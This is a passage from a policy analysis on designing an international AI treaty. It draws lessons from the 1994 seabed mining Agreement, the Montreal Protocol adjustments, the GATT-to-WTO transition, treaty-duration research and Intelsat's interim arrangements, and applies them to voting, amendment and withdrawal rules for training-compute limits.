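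The American government lost little by refusing in 1982 because nobody was mining nodules. Companies already sell frontier AI, and the countries that lead in it gain economic and military power. The United States could therefore lose much more by joining an AI authority than it would have lost by joining the seabed authority. Waiting for it to join would also be more dangerous for everyone else, because a developer outside an AI treaty might build the model that the treaty was meant to prevent, while a mining company outside the seabed treaty could take only some of the nodules.

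An AI authority that dealt only with safety could avoid some of the American objections, because it would not need its own company, a limit on sales to protect competitors, or a duty to hand over technology. The objections about control would be harder to avoid, because an AI authority might have to tighten a training limit every year, whereas the seabed authority could go at least twenty years without changing its system over a member's objection.

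## The Law of the Sea: the rewriting of 1994 and what it achieved

In 1990 neither the seabed authority nor the industry it would govern existed. Over the next four years, governments rewrote the 1982 mining rules so thoroughly that the United States, which had refused to sign the original, signed the new version the day after its adoption. Most other industrial countries joined within about three years. The US Senate has never voted on the treaty, and since 2025 the US government has been preparing to license mining on the international seabed unilaterally.

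### Why governments reopened the bargain

The mining boom that developing countries had expected never came. Metal prices stayed mostly low through the 1980s, mines on land met the world's needs, and no company began commercial mining at sea. The ceiling on seabed production therefore protected nobody, and the authority had no mining income to share, so developing countries could make large concessions on paper without losing any money.

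The end of the Cold War also weakened support for the old rules. Eastern European governments were abandoning central planning, and many developing countries were selling state companies and looking for foreign investors. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) cites "a growing reliance on market principles" as a reason to reconsider the mining system.

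Guyana then set a deadline by becoming the sixtieth state to ratify the Convention, on 16 November 1993. The Convention would therefore enter into force exactly a year later, with the rules of 1982 intact. By the following July 61 states had ratified, and the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) pointed out that all except Iceland were developing countries. The authority would start work without the industrial countries. Its members would also have to fund it without most of the wealthy countries, because Part XI obliged members to help finance the authority's first mine as well as its staff and meetings.

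Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, had already begun informal consultations in July 1990, and his successor, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, continued them. States that had rejected the Convention took part alongside states that had ratified it. They met fifteen times in four years. They started with a list of nine difficult subjects, including voting and the cost of membership, and later dropped the environment because it no longer divided them. In August 1993 several delegates from industrial and developing countries circulated an unsigned draft, which delegates called the Boat Paper after the picture on its cover. It became the basis of the final text.

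The General Assembly adopted the result on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

### What the Agreement changed

| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | The Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A ceiling on nickel from the seabed | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Miners had to license it to the authority's company if the company could not buy an equivalent | The company buys it on the open market, and the authority may ask miners and their governments to help |
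| The authority's company | Members had to finance its first mine | Members owe it no money, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Fees | $500,000 to apply, then $1 million a year from the start of the contract | $250,000 to apply for exploration, and no fixed yearly fee until production |
| Budget | No guaranteed role for the largest contributors | A Finance Committee, on which the five largest contributors sit, decides by consensus |
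| Amendment | A review conference could impose changes on a state that refused them | No such conference, and the Council must approve any change by consensus |

The company, called the Enterprise, lost the most. It now has to follow the same rules as private miners. A miner that surveys two sites and gives one to the authority has the first right to become the Enterprise's partner there. The Enterprise has at least fifteen years to apply to use the site. If it doesn't, the miner can apply, provided it offers the Enterprise a share. In 2026 the Enterprise was led by an interim director and did not have a mine.

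The new voting rules addressed Ronald Reagan's complaint that the United States would have too little control. The Council still has 36 members, but its four consumers now form one voting chamber, its four investors a second and its four exporters a third. The developing countries among the remaining members form a fourth. When consensus fails, most of the important decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any one chamber can block them. Three consumers can defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. To block a decision that required three-quarters of the votes under the 1982 rules, the United States would have needed nine allies, whereas it would now need two.

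However, those two would have to come from its own chamber, whose other members in recent years have included China, Japan and Russia. A group veto is less useful to a state that shares its group with rivals, and an AI authority that put the United States and China in one chamber of "leading developers" would have the same problem.

The Agreement guarantees a seat among the consumers to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force. That state is the United States, though the text doesn't name it. Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep the seat even if China's economy became larger. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, the Board reassesses each year which members are the most advanced.

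Reagan had also complained that companies had no assured access to the seabed. Under the Agreement, once the authority's expert commission recommends a company's plan, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two votes in a chamber of four can therefore prevent a rejection. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically. A government whose company wants to mine can demand that the Council finish the necessary rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the company's application under whatever rules exist.

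Some of Part XI survived. The seabed remains the common heritage of mankind, and miners still need a contract from the authority, which still reserves sites for developing countries and is supposed to share its income. The clause that worried American officials, on sharing income with peoples who are not yet independent, also stayed. But the Council can adopt rules for sharing income only by consensus, so the United States could block them if it sat on the Council.

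### A second treaty instead of an amendment

The governments left the text of Part XI intact and changed its effect through a separate treaty, the 1994 Agreement. Under the Agreement, the two texts form a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever they conflict. The production ceiling, for example, is still in the Convention, but the Agreement states that the ceiling "shall not apply".

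Any state that ratified the Convention after 28 July 1994 automatically accepted the Agreement too, so it could not choose the old mining rules. No state could accept the Agreement without the Convention.

States that had already ratified the Convention had to consent to the Agreement separately, so it offered them a simplified procedure. A state that signed under this procedure and did not object in writing within twelve months of the Agreement's adoption became bound without a second ratification. Some early members never signed or otherwise accepted the Agreement and so are not formally bound by it, but in practice they take part in the authority under the new rules.

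Because the Agreement applied provisionally at first, the authority never had to operate under the 1982 rules. States that had supported the Agreement in the General Assembly applied it from 16 November 1994, the day the Convention entered into force, unless they notified the United Nations otherwise. The Agreement entered into force definitively on 28 July 1996, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. This required forty states to join, including at least seven from a list of countries involved in early seabed mining, five of them developed. The United States was on the list, but the other countries could reach the threshold without it.

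Governments probably avoided a formal amendment because the Convention's rules made one difficult. A change to Part XI needed the approval of the authority's Council and Assembly, neither of which would exist until the old rules were in force, and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties. Industrial countries would have had to join on terms they had refused and trust the others to change them as promised, or stay out and have no vote on the change. A separate treaty let members and non-members negotiate as equals. Developing countries' governments could probably also defend an agreement on "implementation" at home more easily than a repeal.

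The method depended on nearly everyone wanting the same result. If twenty of the early members had insisted on keeping the production ceiling, the authority would have had two sets of rules for the same seabed.

### Who joined

Germany acceded in October 1994, Italy in January 1995 and Britain in July 1997. None of the three had voted for the Convention in 1982. France, Japan and China ratified in 1996, Russia in 1997 and Canada in 2003. About 170 states are now parties.

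The new terms probably brought in Britain and Germany, which had refused to sign the Convention largely because of Part XI. They are a weaker explanation for why France and Japan joined, since both had signed the original and might have ratified it eventually. The four countries that voted against the Convention in 1982 (the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela) have still not joined. Three of them had objected mainly to other parts of it, so better mining rules gave them no reason to join.

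The United States was a provisional member of the authority, with a seat on the Council. Provisional membership could last only until 16 November 1998, and when it ended the United States lost its seat and its vote. The deadline had little effect in Washington because no American company was ready to mine. The other members have kept the place open. They elected Italy to the consumers' group in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

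### Why the United States did not ratify

The Agreement met Reagan's 1982 demands on mining, access, voting and technology almost completely. It met his demand on amendments indirectly. An amendment could in theory still bind a state that refused it, but only after a Council with an American member had approved it. George Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state, wrote in 2007 that the changes had made the treaty acceptable. The last of Reagan's six objectives was a text that the Senate was likely to approve.

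President Bill Clinton sent the Convention and the Agreement to the Senate in October 1994. A month later Republicans won control of the Senate, and Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and held no vote on it. Under later chairmen the committee approved the treaty twice, by 19 votes to none in February 2004 and by 17 to 4 in October 2007, after President George W. Bush asked for ratification. Senate leaders did not schedule a vote of the full Senate either time.

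The last serious attempt at US ratification came in 2012. The secretaries of state and defence and the most senior general all testified for the treaty, and six more generals and admirals followed in June. They argued that the navy should not have to rely on custom for its rights of passage, because other states could dispute custom or try to change it. The US Chamber of Commerce and the oil industry's main association also supported ratification. On 16 July, opponents announced that 34 Republican senators had pledged to vote no, just enough to block the treaty. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican who supported the treaty, thought the opposition was about the coming election and that the votes might appear afterwards, but they did not.

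Opponents made several arguments:

- The United States would lose some of its sovereignty to international bodies and courts.
- Other governments could use the treaty's rules on pollution to sue it over its environmental policy.
- Its navy already had the rights in question and the strength to defend them.
- American companies would have to pay for the use of the continental shelf, and other governments would help to decide who got the money.

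The last objection concerned oil and gas more than nodules. A country that drills on its continental shelf more than 200 miles from shore must, after five years of production, pay a share of the value through the authority, rising from 1 to 7 per cent. This rule is outside Part XI, and the negotiators of 1994 did not change it. The rewriting had removed most of the objections of 1982, but senators could still object to other parts of the 320-article treaty. Some critics objected to the treaty on principle. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, told a Senate committee in 2004 that the treaty had been a "bad bargain" and that ratifying it would reduce the country's capacity for self-government.

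### Mining under American law

In March 2025 The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, announced that an American subsidiary would apply to mine under the US seabed law of 1980. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin still holds two of the four exploration licences that the US government issued under that law in 1984, but nobody has ever mined under one.

Donald Trump signed an order on 24 April 2025 telling officials to speed up such applications. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) let companies apply to explore and to mine in a single step. TMC filed the next day and enlarged the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of that area overlaps sites that the seabed authority has already assigned to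 TMC's subsidiaries in Tonga and Nauru (called Naoero in recent documents).

Others followed. Alberts and Alegría found in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that at least seven companies had filed about a dozen applications since April 2025. In the part of the Pacific richest in nodules, the areas under American licence or application total about half the area the authority has allotted there in 25 years.

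No company had a permit to mine by late November 2026. NOAA had expected to decide by the end of October whether to certify TMC's combined application, a finding that the company has the money, skill and equipment for its plan. It now expects to decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). After certification, NOAA would still have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). TMC hopes for a final decision in the first quarter of 2027. NOAA official Erik Noble was more cautious and promised the first mining permit within twelve months, according to Van Dyke's industry-friendly *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. Conservation groups are already suing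 NOAA for certifying another of TMC's applications.

NOAA, like American miners in the 1970s, regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, which anyone may exercise with reasonable regard for others. Leticia Carvalho, who heads the seabed authority, said in March 2025 that mining without the authority's approval would break international law. The United States never accepted Part XI, so its case is stronger than a member's would be. But nearly every other state has accepted that only the authority can grant rights to these minerals, and parties to the Convention must not recognise rights claimed outside it.

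The authority is poorly placed to compete for miners because it has never finished its own mining rules. In 2021 Nauru used the two-year clause of the 1994 Agreement to demand the rules, and the Council missed the deadline in July 2023. In March 2026 Carvalho said she wanted the rules finished by the end of the year, partly in reaction to Trump, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which opposes mining, replied that finished rules would not bring the companies back. The Council ended its July session without finishing the rules.

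Besides the wording of the rules, the members disagree about whether to start mining. Forty-six states want a moratorium or pause because scientists know too little about the damage mining might do. The Council must adopt mining rules by consensus, a requirement that dates from 1982, so a few determined members can delay them. Companies are losing patience. The authority's commission reported in July that many had spent much less on exploration than they had planned and blamed the missing rules.

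Members have condemned the American plan more readily than they have acted against it. China, Russia and the African states protested in July that applications under American law covered about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise. France and Spain said any mining outside the authority violates international law. But the Assembly could not agree to ask the Convention's tribunal for an opinion on the legal consequences, and postponed the matter to 2027.

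The authority had also begun an inquiry into whether its contractors were undermining the system. It wrote to 21 of them in January 2026, and all denied any breach. TMC's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga took the authority to the tribunal. On 18 July, the tribunal's seabed chamber ordered the authority to explain its procedure and treat the subsidiaries fairly. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presented this as a victory for the rule of law. Greenpeace pointed out that the chamber had not found that the authority violated anyone's rights. Two days after the order, the Council extended the Nauruan subsidiary's exploration contract for five years (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Several members insisted that the extension did not settle the inquiry. For now, TMC has a claim to some of the same nodules under both systems.

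### Three readings of the case, and what each implies for AI

Supporters of an AI authority can reasonably cite 1994 as proof that renegotiation works. Before the old rules took effect, governments revised a treaty that most industrial states had avoided, and nearly all of those states joined. The deadline helped because both sides would have suffered from missing it. An AI treaty could create similar pressure by setting a date on which weak or unfinished terms would take effect.

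The concessions were unusually easy to make, though, because no mines were operating in 1994. The production ceiling and the duty to share technology had no practical value at that point, and without them the authority could still do its main job of granting secure title to mine sites. If the United States refused to join an AI authority founded with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on training runs, the members could offer it a permanent seat, lower fees and better protection for company secrets, and the authority would still serve its purpose. But if the United States objected to the limit itself, removing it would bring in a pivotal state and leave the authority unable to stop a dangerous training run. The case therefore supports founding a body whose core task the holdouts already accept and bargaining later over money and control, but it offers little hope of persuading holdouts to accept a core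 task they reject.

In the United States, the concessions won over three presidents, the armed forces, much of industry, and large majorities of the Senate committee in 2004 and 2007. They failed to win the last few votes in the Senate, where a hostile chairman had also kept the treaty from a vote for years. The bleaker reading of the American record, that concessions do not secure ratification, therefore goes a little too far.

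The other members also gave up their bargaining power too early by making every concession permanent in 1994, whether or not the United States ratified, so they had little left to offer in 2012. AI negotiators could instead offer a holdout terms, such as a guaranteed seat, that take effect only when it ratifies and expire if it has not done so within a few years. This would have been hard in 1994, because Britain and Germany wanted most of the same changes and the members could not withdraw them from one country alone. It would be easier with an AI treaty if only one or two states were holding out. Before making the offer, negotiators should also consult the legislators whose votes they need. A treaty limited to AI accidents would give opponents fewer clauses to attack than one covering the whole ocean.

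On the third reading, the United States stayed out because it could benefit from most of the rules without joining. It already claimed the navigation rights and the 200-mile zone, and in December 2023 it used the Convention's method to announce the limits of its continental shelf beyond 200 miles. It also attends the authority's meetings as an observer. This explains the long delay better than any defect in the 1994 terms, since a government that already has most of the benefits has little reason to fight its own Senate for the rest.

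An AI authority would therefore need something it could withhold from outsiders, such as a safety certificate required to sell models in member countries. The seabed authority's equivalent is a title to a mine site that most of the world recognises, and companies have valued it even when their government did not. In 2013 a British subsidiary of Lockheed Martin obtained an exploration contract from the authority with Britain's sponsorship, although its parent already held American licences. TMC is keeping its contracts through Nauru and Tonga while it applies in Washington, which suggests it does not consider an American permit a full substitute.

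An AI authority might therefore reach some companies in a holdout state through their business in member countries. TMC's case shows how this can fail. The Seabed Authority's contracts are with TMC's subsidiaries, while the application under American law comes from a sister company, and members are still arguing over what they can demand of a corporate group. An AI company could divide itself in the same way, with one subsidiary selling certified models in Europe while another trained uncertified ones at home. To prevent this, the AI authority would have to make certification depend on the whole group's conduct, and write that into its rules before the first company applied.

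## Rules for changing an agreement already in force

In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed rules through a second treaty instead of an amendment. Negotiators of an AI treaty can plan for change from the start. Suppose their treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and exempts armed forces. The parties could later change it in six ways:

- An amendment rewrites the text, for example to remove the military exemption. Unless the treaty has its own rule, it binds only the parties that accept it.
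- A technical adjustment changes a number or a list, such as the 10²⁴ limit, by a vote that binds every party without a new ratification.
- A protocol is a further treaty attached to the first, perhaps on military models, and binds the states that ratify it.
- A review conference is a scheduled meeting to discuss how well the treaty works. It changes nothing unless the parties then use another method.
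- An expiry date ends the treaty unless the parties renew it.
- Replacement means that states write a new treaty and leave the old one.

### Technical adjustment in the Montreal Protocol

Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows the parties to tighten its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by vote. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limit binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

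The voting rule of 1987 favoured large users. The two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals, so a few industrial countries could have blocked any cut. The London Amendment of 1990, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that condition with the two majorities. The parties also agreed at that meeting to create a fund for poorer countries. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within about two years. The money probably mattered more to them than the voting change, but this is a clear case of important holdouts joining after members improved a treaty's terms.

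Adjustments greatly tightened the Protocol's main obligation. In 1987 industrial countries had promised only to halve their use of the most important CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The 1992 change bound every party from September 1993, ten months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Other adjustments were small. In 1995, for example, delegates lowered a number in the formula limiting one group of CFC substitutes from 3.1 to 2.8.

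Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is much slower. The parties adopted four amendments between 1990 and 1999, but the last of the 197 parties did not finish ratifying them until 2014, according to UNEP. A fifth amendment, adopted in 2016, covers chemicals that warm the climate but do little harm to the ozone layer. Governments had discussed these chemicals for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work towards an amendment. The US Senate approved the fifth amendment in 2022.

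Governments accepted majority voting on the limits partly because a vote could only change how far and how fast they cut chemicals they had already agreed to control. They could also leave the Protocol on a year's notice after their first few years. By most accounts, they have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule probably still helped, because a reluctant government knew the others could outvote it.

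In 1990 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out of ozone-depleting substances whenever the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened its schedule, so that each vote would also affect American companies. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to treat the parties' decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide as binding American law. If an AI authority could adjust a training limit, Congress would have to give an American regulator similar instructions in advance.

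### The review conference that the United Nations never held

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller states disliked the veto that the United Nations Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 was partly a concession to them. It required the General Assembly to consider calling a conference to review the Charter if nobody had called one within ten years. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's eleven members could then call the conference, and no permanent member could veto the decision.

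In 1955 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference to review the UN Charter "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to suggest when. The conference has never been held. The smaller states could call one, but they had little to gain from insisting, because any change to the Charter, including removing the veto, still needed ratification by all five permanent members.

The Charter is hard to amend, but it has been done. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. Only one permanent member voted in favour, but all five ratified the change within two years. Dozens of newly independent states wanted more seats, and the permanent members could agree because they kept their vetoes.

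A state that accepts poor terms in return for a promised review should therefore ask what happens if the review fails. The Charter provides no consequence, so its promise of a review was worth little. Under the 1982 seabed treaty, three-quarters of the members could have imposed changes after a failed review, which was one reason the United States refused to join. An AI treaty could use a milder consequence, such as letting the dissatisfied state leave on short notice without the usual penalties.

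### Leaving the old trade agreement

Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) could amend most of its rules by a two-thirds majority, but an amendment bound only those that accepted it. By the 1980s the United States and the European Community wanted new rules on services and patents, but many developing countries resisted. Governments had earlier put some new rules into optional side agreements, but most developing countries had not signed them.

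This time the negotiators put everything into a single package and founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) to administer it. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) describes how the two largest traders then joined the WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their legal duty to give GATT members low tariffs. A country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two richest markets. Almost every GATT member had joined the WTO by early 1997.

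The package combined coercion with concessions. Rich countries promised to end their quotas on clothing imports and accepted a stronger system for settling disputes. But developing countries could no longer take those benefits and refuse the rest of the package.

Replacing the old agreement worked because most of its value depended on the states that left. The United States and China could replace an AI authority they disliked in the same way, by founding another one and selling advanced chips only to its members. A group of middle powers could not use this tactic against the United States, which would lose little if they left.

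### How long an agreement should last

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, argues that governments limit how long an agreement lasts when they are unsure who will benefit from it. Suppose two states expect to share a yearly gain of 10 equally, but one may turn out to get 9 and the other 1, and neither knows which it will be. A cautious government might reject that risk in a permanent agreement but accept it for five years, after which the two states can renegotiate the split. A permanent agreement is better if the burden of renegotiating outweighs the benefit of correcting the imbalance.

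In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested this on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. As she predicted, governments chose a fixed term more often when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiation would be costly. The test is good evidence about why governments choose fixed terms, but it doesn't show that agreements with fixed terms achieve more.

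In an earlier article (2001), she used the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but West Germany, Italy and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently under an untested treaty. The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide how to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The deadline had given states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power, which they used to get a promise of a nuclear test ban by 1996. Governments finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the states that gave up the deadline can no longer use it to bargain.

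James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives another reason for a short term. Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time can enforce an agreement more easily, since a cheat has more future cooperation to lose. But they also bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Suppose the better side of a bargain is worth 1 a year to a state, and the state loses 3 for each year without an agreement. If the agreement will last two years, the better side is worth only 2, less than the state would lose from a year's delay. If it will last thirty, the state could hold out for nearly ten years and still come out ahead if it won.

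Both arguments apply strongly to AI. Nobody knows whether a limit on training would help the United States or China more after five years, and both would fight hard over terms meant to last for decades. They would learn from a trial period only if they could separate the treaty's effects from other changes in AI during those years. The term would also have to be short by diplomatic standards, because training becomes more efficient quickly.

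The parties to an agreement with an expiry date may fail to renew it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026 without a successor. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by keeping the old terms in force until the parties agreed on new ones, but the state that benefited most from the old terms would then have no reason to hurry to reach an agreement.

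### Why some bodies change more readily

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Phillip Lipscy (2017) compares the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which governments founded together in 1944 with nearly the same members and similar voting rules. A country that dislikes the Bank's terms for a development loan can go to a regional bank or another government, but a country in a currency crisis has traditionally had few alternatives to the Fund. Lipscy argues that the Bank therefore had to adapt more quickly as economic power shifted. Japan became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in the mid-1980s but not the Fund's until the early 1990s.

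The comparison is persuasive because the two bodies are otherwise so alike, although a few years' difference in one country's rank would be weak evidence on its own. Lipscy's book tests the argument on several other organisations.

If he is right, the parts of an AI authority that face competition will change most easily. Countries that dislike its training courses or technical standards could turn to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so the authority would have to listen to them. Its limits on dangerous AI training work only if no rival body offers looser ones, so members without a good alternative to membership would struggle to change those limits, however unfair they became. The United States, which can do well outside the authority, would find it much easier. An authority that is hard to leave keeps its members but removes their best means of getting better terms, so it needs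 fairer voting rules than one they can easily leave.

### A framework convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas propose agreeing on a framework convention first and adding protocols later, so that the treaty can change over time. They worry that a treaty with detailed rules could lock in today's mistakes for decades, because large treaties are hard to amend. They also fear that the United States and its allies will write one AI treaty, about the safety of models, while China leads developing countries into another, about sharing the benefits. A broad convention could include both groups by setting general duties that each could accept.

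Part of that forecast has come true, since China has founded its organisation and the Nordic governments have begun a separate effort on safety. The United States has joined neither. A framework convention might still unite the other governments, because many of them want both safety and access to the technology. Protocols are usually open only to the parent convention's members, so a government that expected to care about a later protocol would have some reason to join early.

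The main weakness of framework conventions is the delay before their protocols take effect. Villalobos and Maas count eleven years between the climate convention's entry into force and that of its first protocol, and ten for the biodiversity convention. The gap for the ozone convention was only four months, but ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem, and scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments often choose a framework convention because they cannot agree on detailed rules, and the same disagreement then delays the protocols.

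To avoid this, Villalobos and Maas suggest listing the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. They would also let the members' regular conference develop a basic inspection system without a new protocol, and limit access to members' markets to those that follow the rules. The deadlines are the weakest of these ideas because members could negotiate without reaching agreement, and could miss a deadline as easily as the United Nations postponed its review. Restricting market access is more promising because a government that delayed would lose something.

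Under one proposal, the convention's firm rules might include bans on some highly advanced systems, such as those capable of long-range planning. That was optimistic, since companies already sell agents that plan their own work and the American government opposes global limits. Accident reporting is a more realistic subject for the first firm rules. The convention could then let members change the reporting form and the definition of a serious accident by vote, and leave training limits to a later protocol.

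### What an AI treaty could leave to a vote

States can leave a question to a vote if they can estimate in advance how much losing could hurt them. Good candidates include the list of tests that a model must pass, the methods for counting chips, and the format of reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable procedure for technical changes to its lists. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, it takes effect for everyone. If a party objects, the question goes to the full membership. Members used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok family of nerve agents, after one of them was used in the attempted murder of a former Russian spy in England.

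No major state would let a majority decide whether the treaty covers its armed forces, who may enter its military data centres, how many votes it has, or when others may use force against it. It is less clear whether a majority should be able to change training limits. Lowering a limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP could close part of a country's industry or end its lead, even though the change looks technical. Requiring separate majorities of the leading AI states and the rest, as the Montreal Protocol does with developed and developing countries, would reassure the leaders. With only two states in the leading group, however, each would have a veto.

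The main drafts handle change very differently.

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to training limits | Yearly conference, with no voting rule, until a future agency takes over | Majority of a council of fifteen | Approval by both the United States and China |
| Amendment of the main text | No procedure | Acceptance by every party, or no objection within 90 days if the council recommends it | Agreement between the United States and China |
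| Review conference | At least once a year | Every three years | Every three years |
| Duration | No expiry date | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Miotti expects the limits to fall as training becomes more efficient but provides no way to settle disagreements about the new limits. Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, one small state can block any amendment, while eight council members can change the limit that matters most to the United States and China. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, the United States and China could rewrite the treaty for every member, and the others could only make suggestions. A third country's parliament would have to approve in advance whatever those two governments later agreed. The US Senate might also object, because the draft lets an American official on the Council accept an amendment without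 the Senate's consent.

None of the three drafts has an expiry date, although their subject is about as uncertain as any that Koremenos studied. This fits their purpose, because a ban that lapsed would let everyone resume at once. The two later drafts also strongly discourage withdrawal by requiring a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them unusable, during the notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A state that expected to want better terms later would hesitate to join under these conditions, because it could hardly threaten to leave.

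### Pressure from the strong, or abandonment

Critics of easy change argue that it encourages the strongest members to keep asking for more. If a vote can raise the training limit, companies and governments will lobby for a higher one before every meeting, and a small state that depends on American chips may find it hard to refuse. When the text is hard to change, that state can answer that the matter is settled. Scher and colleagues make a similar case for requiring both leading governments to agree, which they expect to protect the limits from short-term pressure.

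The usual reply is that a strong state will leave a treaty it cannot change. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on defences against long-range missiles. By the late 1990s the United States wanted a wider defence and asked Russia to modify the treaty. Russia's veto preserved the wording for a few years, but the United States withdrew in 2002 and the treaty ended.

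That case shows that a veto over amendments cannot keep a powerful state in a treaty it is willing to leave. An amendment rule can still protect a treaty from smaller demands, which a government would make if doing so were easy but would not leave over. The case doesn't prove that Russia should have given way, because a treaty changed to allow everything the United States wanted might have restrained very little.

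A training limit also weakens as training becomes more efficient, even if nobody changes it. A veto over changes can therefore keep the number fixed even as the limit becomes less restrictive. Under the rule Scher and colleagues propose, either leading government could loosen the treaty by refusing to update it.

Drafters could reverse this by writing a yearly reduction into the treaty. The limit would fall by two-thirds each year, in line with the estimated gain in efficiency, unless a large majority, including both leading states, voted to stop it. A technical panel could set a smaller reduction if progress slowed, but could not exceed two-thirds without a formal amendment. The United States and China would then know the worst case before they ratified, and a government that wanted weaker limits would have to persuade the others rather than just block them. The reductions would eventually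 have to stop, because inspectors would be unable to find very small clusters.

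## Temporary agreements: Intelsat and the AI proposals modelled on it

An interim agreement is a treaty that its parties intend from the start to replace with a renegotiated one. In 1964 the United States and its allies used one to found Intelsat, which owned the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States took about 60 per cent of the votes and promised to renegotiate within a few years. It kept the promise, although the new terms ended its majority. Two researchers have since proposed building advanced AI through a project set up in the same way.

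### A quick agreement on American terms

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in most of the space race but ahead in communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, the American government wanted a satellite system that would reach developing countries and win their goodwill. The telephone company AT&T was planning a system that would mainly link rich countries. To prevent an AT&T monopoly, Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 and told it to build a global system with other countries.

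European governments disliked the prospect of American control and considered threatening to build a rival system. But they realised that they lacked the technology and could not launch communications satellites themselves, so they negotiated as a group for the best terms they could get. In a paper for a meeting in Rome in February 1964, published in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, American diplomats expected their bargaining power to be greatest in the system's early years. They also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the final organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the interim one, which is roughly the trade the two sides made.

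Fifteen countries signed the interim Intelsat agreement on 20 August 1964, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The UK Foreign Office published the text as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The agreement needed only two governments to take effect, so it entered into force the same day. A government that still needed approval at home could apply the agreement provisionally, but if it had neither approved nor applied it within nine months, its signature lapsed. A similar clause in an AI treaty would stop governments from taking credit for signing a treaty they never ratify.

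Each member paid a share of the estimated $200 million cost and had votes in proportion to it. The negotiators based the shares on international telephone traffic but also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. Comsat received 61 per cent for the United States. Britain had 8.4 per cent, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and the Vatican 0.05. Later members could take no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share could not fall below half.

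The United States could decide routine matters alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite and the award of large contracts, it needed another 12.5 points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had insisted on bringing into the talks, had exactly 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed the support of at least one European member. But if the members had not agreed within sixty days on certain matters needed to get the first satellites working, the requirement fell to 8.5. On those matters, the Europeans could delay a decision that the United States and the other three countries supported, but they could not stop it.

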